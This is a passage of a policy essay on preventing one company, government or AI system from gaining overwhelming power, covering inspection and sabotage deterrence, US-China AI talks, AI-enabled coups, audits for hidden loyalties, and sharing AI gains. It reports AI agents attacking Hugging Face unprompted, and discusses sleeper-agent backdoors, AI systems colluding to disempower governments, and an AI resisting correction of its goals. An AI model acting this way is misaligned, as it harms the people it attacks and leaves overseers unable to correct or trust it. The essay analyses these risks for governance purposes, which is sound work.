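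$$(1-p)G - pL$$

Compliance pays only when this is negative, which means

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Inspectors have to catch more than 40% of cheats if $G$ is 4 and $L$ is 6, and more than 90% if $G$ is 9 and $L$ is 1.

Lasting dominance raises $G$ because the winner benefits for longer. Suppose that an advantage in AI is worth 1 a year. If rivals catch up after four years, it is worth about 4 in total. If they never catch up, and the state values each year 5% less than the one before, it is worth 20. With $L$ still at 6, the necessary chance of detection rises from 40% to 77%. $L$ might also fall, because other countries may not dare to punish one that is about to dominate them.

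Inspectors also have to find the project before it succeeds. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each month, they have a 93% chance of finding a project that takes a year. If AI speeds up research enough to finish the same project in three months, the chance falls to 49%. With $G$ at 9 and $L$ at 1, the project's expected value is negative if it takes a year and positive if it takes three months.

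Better inspections raise $p$, and an agreement can also reduce $G$. A state with guaranteed access to good AI has less to gain from a secret project, and a cheater's lead will be shorter if the other members can restart their own research quickly. But a state that suspects its rival of cheating may start a secret project for protection, even if it would have preferred that both comply. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would let America and China each check on the other by their own means, as well as through a shared inspectorate.

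### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

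Rivals would have reason to stop the project because it might give one state power over all the others, or because its builders might lose control of the AI. Rivals could start by sabotaging it secretly, using spies to persuade an insider to tamper with the training data or hackers to spoil a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre.

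Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff largely exists already, because AI projects are hard to protect from sabotage. They want governments to stabilise it by explaining what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities. AI-assisted inspections could also reassure each side without revealing too many secrets.

Sabotage has to work reliably to deter a large gamble. In the cheating model, let $s$ be the chance that sabotage stops a project after rivals detect it. If sabotage fails, the cheating state still gains $G$, although it also suffers $L$. Compliance now pays only when

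$$p > \frac{G}{sG+L}$$

If $G$ is 4 and $L$ is 6, sabotage that works half the time raises the required chance of detection from 40% to 50%. If $G$ is 9 and $L$ is 1, the required chance with the same sabotage would be 164%, so the state would cheat even if detection by rivals were certain.

Critics doubt that states would detect a rival's progress in time. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state could watch its rival's chips and data centres and still miss a breakthrough in methods. MAIM's supporters expect spies to discover such breakthroughs, and AI companies are much easier to infiltrate than weapons laboratories. That may change if governments take over the companies' most important projects and guard them as military secrets.

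The threat also needs a clear red line. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about a research feedback loop that runs without people. MIRI's David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a red line there would come too late and crossing it would be too hard to see, so states need earlier and more visible lines. METR's experience supports his argument. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up, and a foreign spy would probably know less.

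Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think deterrence can start with imperfect red lines, which states can then clarify through talks. This is plausible for a red line based on the size of a data centre, but less so for one based on the share of research that AI does, which even the developer may not know precisely.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison with nuclear weapons and warn that sabotage could lead to war. Mutual assured destruction gives each side a reason not to attack first, whereas MAIM depends on one side attacking before a rival's project is finished. Leaders might also have very little time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the Cuban missile crisis sped up tenfold to last 31 hours.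 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

Supporters of MAIM answer that quiet cyber sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, and that putting data centres in remote places would keep civilians out of danger. They could also argue that a state facing permanent domination would be tempted to attack even without a written doctrine. This is a good reason to discuss the danger openly, but it does not show that the standoff would be safe.

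A state could also divide its AI training among many sites and keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so bombing one building would not end the project. Covert sabotage can still work, because an insider who corrupts shared software or data damages every site that uses it. But the attackers might not know whether they had succeeded, and would then have to choose between hoping they had and attacking again more openly.

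Even a credible threat might not stop a supercompetitor. A company that wins one market after another may never do anything that looks like a bid for domination, and few governments would risk war to stop it from selling cheaper drugs. The threat also mainly protects states that can carry it out. Kenya could not sabotage an American or Chinese project, and could not be sure that another state would act on its behalf.

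Accidents become more dangerous when states expect sabotage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had told them to. If they had attacked a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government might have assumed that the US government was responsible.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to set up a way to explain such accidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks did not cover export controls on chips. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of that round of trade consultations.

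After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China calls it the AI Dialogue in the statement included in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Beijing said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

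The September announcement left out most of the practical details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the channel had no starting date and that the governments had not specified which incidents they would report or what they would tell each other.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, describes some of the steps still needed to set up the channel. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff. He thinks the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.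 Reports of such incidents would not reveal that a competitor's lead was growing if it caused no incident.

Bessent gave a little more detail in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his plan for the two countries to share testing methods and set up a hotline for serious incidents while continuing to compete. Shared tests could be more useful than the hotline for spotting a lead, because each government could compare its best models with the other's on the same scale. But each would have a reason to leave its best model out of the tests.

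Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, the Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two sides did not include this in any written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether an officer who approves an AI's plan in a few seconds counts as human involvement.

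The understanding could make an accidental war less likely, but it does not limit either country's lead. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their technological advantage because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips continues. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

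Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first AI dialogue in September, and the next was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published any result. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion that September's modest agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit now.

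Nuclear diplomacy also began with modest steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and did not agree to limit their strategic missiles until 1972. Nine years of gradual trust-building would probably be too slow for AI, where the lead can change within months. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) draws on the nuclear history to argue for a rapid move to détente and AI arms control, though he saw little sign of an agreement when he wrote in June.

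### The United Nations and the middle powers

Other countries can take part in the UN process but have little control over the leading developers. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first two meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research without telling governments what to do, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. They could give smaller countries reliable evidence of a growing lead, but they can't inspect a data centre or punish anyone, which makes them much weaker than the agency Guterres supported in 2023. VOA reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

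Middle powers have influence over the supply of chips. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that such countries form a coalition without waiting for America or China. Its members would halt dangerous AI development at home and put growing economic pressure on countries that refused to join.

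A coalition like this could hurt both leaders at once, since China also wants better chip-making machines. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Washington could respond with tariffs or threats to withdraw protection. Each supplier would also lose income and might leave the coalition if the others would bear that cost without it.

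The middle powers' position could weaken. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no single country controls them. But TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that in November President Trump promised to ban American companies from building data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. A ban would leave allied governments with fewer data centres on their own territory to inspect or use in an emergency.

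Countries that supply the chip industry might do better by asking for less than a halt to AI development. For example, the Netherlands could make servicing of ASML's machines conditional on equal access to the best American models, and Taiwan could do the same with chip production. American companies would find that easier to accept than a ban, and refusing would hurt them more as their need for new chips grew.

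## Limiting what a leading company, government or AI system can do

If rivals fail to keep up, laws and technical safeguards can still limit what the leader does with its AI. Turning a lead into money, political influence or force has always required the cooperation of many people. AI could allow a company or government to do without most of them.

### How a lead becomes power

A company whose AI designs better drugs and runs better factories than anyone else's can gain political influence most easily by spending its profits on politics. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent roughly $16 billion on the 2024 US federal elections. A company with $100 billion in annual profit could match that total with about a sixth of it.

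In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a possible future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most generous handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Much of this could be legal, so there might never be an obvious moment for a court to intervene.

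A leader can also gain influence because others depend on its AI. Cotra compares needing AI to counter other people's AI to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already need AI to fix flaws as fast as other people's AI can find them, and auditors may need it to detect AI-enabled fraud. If the leader's AI is far better than the rest, a government may need that same AI to protect itself from it. Its police and army would then rely on one company. Cotra writes that if the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government.

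She also considers a company that keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) calls this route "self-built hard power". It would take time, because weapons need factories and test sites, which satellites can find. A cyberattack needs neither, but shutting down a power grid does not by itself let the attacker govern anyone.

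### AI-enabled coups

Most people who seize power use an existing army, whose soldiers may refuse orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Drones trained to obey him would have carried out his orders, but some commanders and soldiers held back, and 190 legislators got inside and voted against the decree within hours.

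Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check even in established democracies. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The people most likely to use it for a coup, in their view, are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. They describe three dangers:

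- **Open loyalty.** A leader could replace the soldiers and civil servants he now depends on with AI that takes orders only from him.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A developer could train an AI that appears to serve the government but secretly serves one person. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the only AI able to plan a coup, because their project is far ahead or because they control its best models from within.

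An elected leader might not need a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes a leader who uses AI surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition. He already has the police and the legal authority, which a company's chief executive would have to acquire, so AI only has to make him less dependent on the people who carry out his orders.

### Estimates of who would take control

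The most detailed recent estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a Forethought newsletter post that was also posted on LessWrong in November under the name nonplus. It estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

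Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both conditions hold would therefore attribute only about 11.5 percentage points of risk to this source. The estimate leaves out the separate danger of AI systems pursuing their own goals, as well as the possibility of a supercompetitor that wins in most markets but never governs anyone.

The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Most of the total risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%. nonplus says the ranges are wide and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make these guesses consistent, but it adds no independent evidence that they are right.

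The author puts the company figure low mainly because the company's own government could step in. To stop the company, the government would have to notice its growing power, decide to act in time, and succeed. If the chances of these are 90%, 80% and 90%, the government fails to stop the company about 35% of the time. If all three chances fall to 60%, it fails about 78% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the government. If the 8% figure were based on the first set, the second would raise it to about 18%, more than all the other routes now contribute combined.

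Each step could fail. No law requires a company to report a large lead, and it may keep its most capable models internal. A government that relies on the company for its defence, or fears a Chinese lead, may hesitate to act. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition, including an army that the president sends to stop them.

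That last argument applies only once the AI is strong enough to resist. Before then, the police can arrest the company's executives and cut off the electricity to its data centres. So the reasoning behind the 8% is strongest if progress is gradual or the government acts early. Cotra's company becomes much more plausible if AI research speeds up so much that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming before officials understand it.

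The 8% also understates the overall danger from companies, because a company that wins over a head of government instead of defeating him counts under the joint route. Buying influence is cheaper than fighting an army, and a president who wants to stay in office could benefit from the deal.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and oversee the projects more closely. These measures work only if the people they restrain cannot remove them.

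| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must authorise use of the strongest models | One person using them in secret | Whoever appoints those people, or runs the servers |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | AI that secretly serves one person | A developer that refuses access, or a government that classifies the model |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Replacing staff who would refuse | Anyone who can retrain the model, or change the law |
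| Several suppliers for the state | Control of the government through one company's AI | The head of government, or suppliers that merge |
| Equal AI for legislatures and courts | An executive that outpaces its overseers | A legislative majority through the budget, or the executive through secrecy |
| Company charters and boards | A chief executive using the AI for himself | Shareholders, directors, or a government that takes over |

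Developers can enforce **joint authorisation** by splitting the key that unlocks a model, so that it runs only when enough keyholders agree. This protection depends more on the keyholders' independence than on their number. Suppose three of five must approve each unusual use, and each has a 20% chance of approving an illegal one, independently of the others. The chance that at least three approve is then about 6%. If the chief executive appoints loyal keyholders and each one's chance rises to 70%, the group approves 84% of the time, more often than a single keyholder would.

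Nuclear launch rules have another limit. Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based missile, but the president alone can order the launch, so the rule restrains the officers and not the president. A rule for AI would have to apply to whoever is in charge and cover versions of the model without safeguards, which developers keep for testing.

**Audits for hidden loyalties** are difficult because a disloyal AI can behave well until it sees a particular signal. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. Three teams found the aim. The fourth failed; it could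 question the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

Auditors therefore need to see how a developer built the model. They would also have to check their own AI tools, since a disloyal tool could hide another AI's secret loyalty. Tools from a rival developer would help, if they were good enough to examine the leader's model. Someone who planted a secret loyalty would try harder to hide it than the researchers did in these experiments.

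**AI that refuses unlawful orders** is Cotra's own preference, along with her rule on selling internal models. Companies would train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls and outside checks to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Such AI could help block unlawful orders, as reluctant soldiers did in Seoul.

But judging whether an order is lawful can take a court months. If an army's AI handled ten million orders a day and wrongly refused one in 10,000, it would refuse a thousand lawful orders daily, and commanders would soon want to turn the refusals off. The AI would make fewer errors if it refused only a short list of clear cases, such as orders to help arrest legislators, conceal records from a court or make its successor secretly loyal to someone, and sent doubtful cases to a judge. A plotter could still divide a coup into harmless-looking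 tasks, such as finding out where each minister will be on a given day, so someone would also need to monitor requests together rather than one at a time.

A leader with a loyal majority could also change the law to allow what he wants to do, and an AI that follows the law would then help him. An AI that followed a constitution instead would have to decide which laws were constitutional, and few people would want to leave that decision to a company's training team.

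Davidson and colleagues recommend **several suppliers** for the systems a government can't do without, so that if one company's AI failed or turned out to be disloyal, another's could take over. This may do little to protect citizens from the government, which can look for the most obliging supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and made an agreement with OpenAI, which said that its contract had similar limits.

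**Equal AI for legislatures and courts** is meant to help them keep pace with ministries that use AI. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and may not carry over to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. A legislature in that position could not read a ministry's proposals, let alone investigate them, without AI as good as the ministry's.

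The executive could withhold that AI by calling it secret. A legislature might also give up the help, as the US Congress did in 1995 when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science. Courts also rely on others to enforce their rulings. The US Marshals, who carry out federal court orders, belong to the Justice Department.

**Company charters and boards** are the safeguards closest to the AI, but few have faced a serious test. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic created a trust to choose most of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change this without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's staff had power in 2023 because they were hard to replace. If AI did most of their work, either a chief executive or a board that had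 dismissed one could ignore a walkout.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the deeper objection that nobody designed or tested corporate governance for political power. A chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it. The White House accord of September 2026 nevertheless relies on boards. The accord leaves audits to boards and provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*.

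### A company or a government

A government could answer this objection by running the leading AI project itself. *AGI and World Government* tentatively favours this if the first project to match human abilities might grow into a world government. Unlike a company, a democratic state has elections, courts and some experience of governing. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks full or partial nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. He worries that the executive branch would then control which goals developers give their AI and when they release it.

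One precedent is the East India Company, which began as a trading firm. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* recalls that it went on to raise an army, wage wars, collect taxes and govern territory. Britain's Parliament began to regulate its rule in 1773, and the Crown took over its territories in India in 1858. The state did eventually stop the company, which supports the reasoning behind the 8%. But this took 85 years, and control of India's government passed to the Crown rather than to the people of India.

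Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei telling CBS that one government "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could". He would prefer oversight by a combination of elected governments, though he expects that to take years. The article argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all. This is a fair criticism of leaving the choice to companies, but a democracy that voted to build it would still have to decide who controls it.

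Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the separation of powers to this problem. They divide society into the people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They count AI as an actor because of what it does, such as deciding who gets a loan, without claiming that it is conscious or a legal person. They trace five kinds of power among these four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they believe), authoritative (over binding decisions) and physical. They aim for a federal system with many centres of authority, in which each actor can check the others.

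The map is useful because a rule that takes economic power from a company may give physical power to the state, and adding up all five kinds of power would show this. However, the scheme could fail if every institution used the same AI. A court, a ministry and a newspaper might be legally independent but all get their advice from one company's model. Treating AI as a separate actor could also help a chief executive blame his system for what he told it to do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, so it does not apply to an autocracy that overtakes those countries.

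Separation of powers suggests giving the state the power to stop a company's AI but not to use it. A regulator could suspend an internal model for a few days, and a court would have to approve anything longer. Neither could give the model a task. Seizing the weights would require a vote of the legislature, and the model would then stay switched off until the legislature agreed on who could run it. A president could still claim emergency powers, but officials would at least know that the president was breaking the rules.

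Such a law would be easier to pass before anyone needs it. Democrats take over Congress in 2027 and want action on AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). President Trump could veto a bill that limited his powers, but members of each party have reason to fear what the other might do with the same AI after the next election.

### When the AI system itself leads

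Most of these safeguards assume that AI does what someone tells it. An AI system with its own goals could follow instructions until it no longer had to. People who use AI to seize power would make it easier for such a system to stop obeying. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters have to trust their AI with the takeover, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. A successful plotter might therefore rule only as long as the AI allowed it.

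Having many AI systems might not help either, even if they belong to rival countries. Cotra expects every military to depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI. If the American and Chinese systems both had goals that their governments did not intend, the systems might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

An AI trained to refuse orders might also refuse to let its developer correct a mistake in its goals. One solution is to train the AI so that it can decline a task but never resists being switched off or retrained. That keeps people in control of the AI, but it also lets a plotter who controls the training remove the refusals. Requiring several independent people to approve any retraining would reduce both dangers.

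Axios reported in November 2026 that many at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, a view that critics call "handoverism". Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will. Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

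Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees but thinks that no developer has a workable alternative, short of not building superintelligence. The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control by using well-behaved AI to monitor the rest. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Apollo Research wants developers to tell the government how much of their research loops they have automated, so that officials would at least have warning of a handover.

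Economics offers a more hopeful argument, which does not depend on the AI being well-behaved. It assumes that the AI is far stronger than people, does not care about them and wants to acquire things, some of which people can produce. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a bandit who settles down and rules a territory steals less than one passing through, because he loses future income if he ruins his victims.

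Suppose that people produce 1 unit of output a year if the AI takes nothing, and that they work less as it takes more. If it takes a share $t$, output falls to $1-t$, so the AI gets

$$t(1-t)$$

This is greatest when $t$ is a half. Output is then 0.5, and the AI and the people each get 0.25. A selfish ruler with no rivals therefore leaves people something, but they are much worse off than before.

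People do better if several AI systems compete for them, because each system must take less of what they produce to keep them from leaving. If competition reduced the share taken to 10%, people would produce 0.9 and keep 0.81. This requires that the systems don't collude and that people can move from one to another.

The hardest case is an AI with no long-term interest in people, which might take everything and move on. The economist Peter Leeson studied a similar problem in west central Africa before colonial rule, where armed traders could easily rob the villagers who supplied them. Villagers kept little in stock for the traders to steal and asked for goods on credit, which they repaid later with ivory or rubber. To be repaid, the traders had to leave the villagers alive and able to work. People could likewise refuse to produce what an AI needed until it had paid them. They would probably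 do worse than under a ruler with a lasting interest in their output, but better than if the AI robbed them.

All three bargains fail once the AI no longer needs what people produce. In the example with a single ruler, the AI gets 0.25 a year from the land, energy and materials that people use. If its own machines could produce 0.4 from the same resources, it would gain by taking them. The economic theory of comparative advantage shows that a stronger producer can still gain by trading with a weaker one, but it assumes that the stronger one can't just take what the weaker one owns.

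Horses once had something to trade in this sense. Farmers kept a horse only while its work was worth more than its feed and pasture, and tractors made most horses not worth keeping. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The bargains could still give people time while AI depends on human workers. That time would be valuable if people used it to keep physical control of something the AI could not soon replace. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason to trade generously until its own factories were ready.

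## Preparing for a supercompetitor that is not prevented

People have some bargaining power as long as rulers and employers need their work. A supercompetitor might not need that work, and a government that ran on the supercompetitor's AI might not either. Societies can prepare by claiming a share of the supercompetitor's gains in advance and by making sure that hospitals, courts and power grids could run without it. Both are easier while the supercompetitor still depends on everyone else.

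### What people would lose

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains how human-level AI could leave most people without income or influence, an unlikely but disastrous outcome that he calls a tail risk. He starts with how the economy could produce what he calls an "AI black hole". Governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and help to finance them. The companies can then raise money more cheaply than other firms and buy up their suppliers and customers. Once a customer has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI, the AI companies can also raise their prices, because going back would cost the customer even more.

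The owners of this AI would then have less reason to care about everyone else. Employers have supported schools and hospitals partly because they needed skilled, healthy workers, and rulers have made concessions partly because they feared strikes and revolts. With capable AI and robots, a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its people. Carvalho imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars or pays staff, so the state has no sales or wages to tax.

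People might also become less capable. Suppose AI improves from outperforming half of all programmers to outperforming 85%. Fewer students then bother to learn programming, so the same AI might outperform 95% of the next generation without improving further.

Carvalho finds support for this in history. European elites shared power and built welfare states partly to prevent revolution, which suggests that people gained rights because they could revolt. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and protected them in return. His closest precedent is the colonisation of indigenous societies, many of which lost skills and customs they had kept for thousands of years. But colonial governments deliberately seized land and children and suppressed local culture. This history shows how quickly a society can lose its skills, but not that a new technology would do the same without such policies.

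Economists also disagree about the history of the vote, and some think that elites extended it because of rivalries among themselves. Pensioners are another difficulty for Carvalho. Employers don't need their labour, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Their votes protect them only as long as elections decide who governs. The state could also tax the rich family's land and factory, even if the family sold nothing. And Go players did not give up when AI surpassed them but, as Carvalho himself notes, studied its moves and changed how they play.

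If human-level AI turned out to be cheap, its developers would have much less market power. Carvalho thought DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made this more likely. But *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* argues that the best models could stay very profitable even when good ones are cheap, because in cybersecurity, litigation and trading each side has to match the other's AI. Cheap AI would replace workers just as well as expensive AI would, so it would not restore their bargaining power.

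*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss that could happen without anyone seizing power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly make what people want. If AI did the work, people would have less money to spend and governments would depend less on taxing them.

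Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. These governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and both countries became democracies after about two generations. Norway is an encouraging exception among oil producers, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where a government gets its money, if they exist before the change.

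In Carvalho's scenario a small elite ends up in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to AI systems with no human in control. Evenly matched companies could cause this, since each would have to replace its staff to keep up with the others. Preventing a supercompetitor would therefore not prevent gradual disempowerment. A company without serious rivals might even find it easier to keep people in important jobs, if it chose to.

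*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful if developers need paying customers. A sharp fall in wages could reduce developers' sales and leave them with less money for new data centres, at least until companies and governments bought enough AI to make up for the lost sales.

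Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this process. They suggest starting with measurement, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. One of them, David Duvenaud, also wants more oversight of AI and better ways for people to organise, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*

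Carvalho would choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose council members. They would have no election campaigns for a leader to fund, though it could still try to bribe or persuade them once they were chosen. He accepts that they would have less expertise, but thinks this would matter less once AI could supply it.

### Sharing the gains

A payment of $1 trillion a year would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people only about $122. If it went only to the 340 million Americans, each would get about $2,900. The amount each person receives therefore depends as much on who qualifies as on the size of the fund. The table compares the main ways to raise the money.

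| Tool | Who must agree, and when | How the leader could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The company, before it expects huge profits | Refuse to sign, or record the profits in another company |
| Tax on profits | Legislatures, before the leader can block them | Use tax havens, or reinvest so that it reports little profit |
| Tax on compute | Legislatures where the data centres are, before it can easily move them | Build abroad, or get more work from each chip |
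| Public ownership | The company or a legislature, while the shares are still cheap | Issue new shares, or move its best business to another company |
| Universal capital | The same people, before the shares rise | Buy the shares back from people who need cash |

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It would then owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. In trillions, it owes

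$$0.01\,(2.68-0.268)+0.2\,(5-2.68)\approx 0.488$$

That is $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. If world output were $120 trillion, roughly today's level, a company would have to earn about $6.1 trillion before it owed $1 trillion. A company would therefore owe very little under the clause until it was already extremely large.

This also makes the promise cheap to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of such profits, though their assumptions seem to give nearer $1.1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $447 million in cash. American courts judge a company's gifts by what its directors knew at the time, so a promise that later cost hundreds of billions could still be lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005,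 when the company was small, which later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

Unlike most taxes, the clause could also send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way, because taxes might not be enough if a few developers made monopoly profits. But a leader that reinvested all its earnings might report no profit and owe nothing under either the clause or a profit tax.

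Carvalho expects governments to lose income tax revenue just as more people need support. They would then have to negotiate new taxes with the AI companies, which could demand a say in how the money was spent. Countries without a leading developer would be in an even weaker position. An American company could hold its patents and software in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using them, so the subsidiaries would have little profit to tax.

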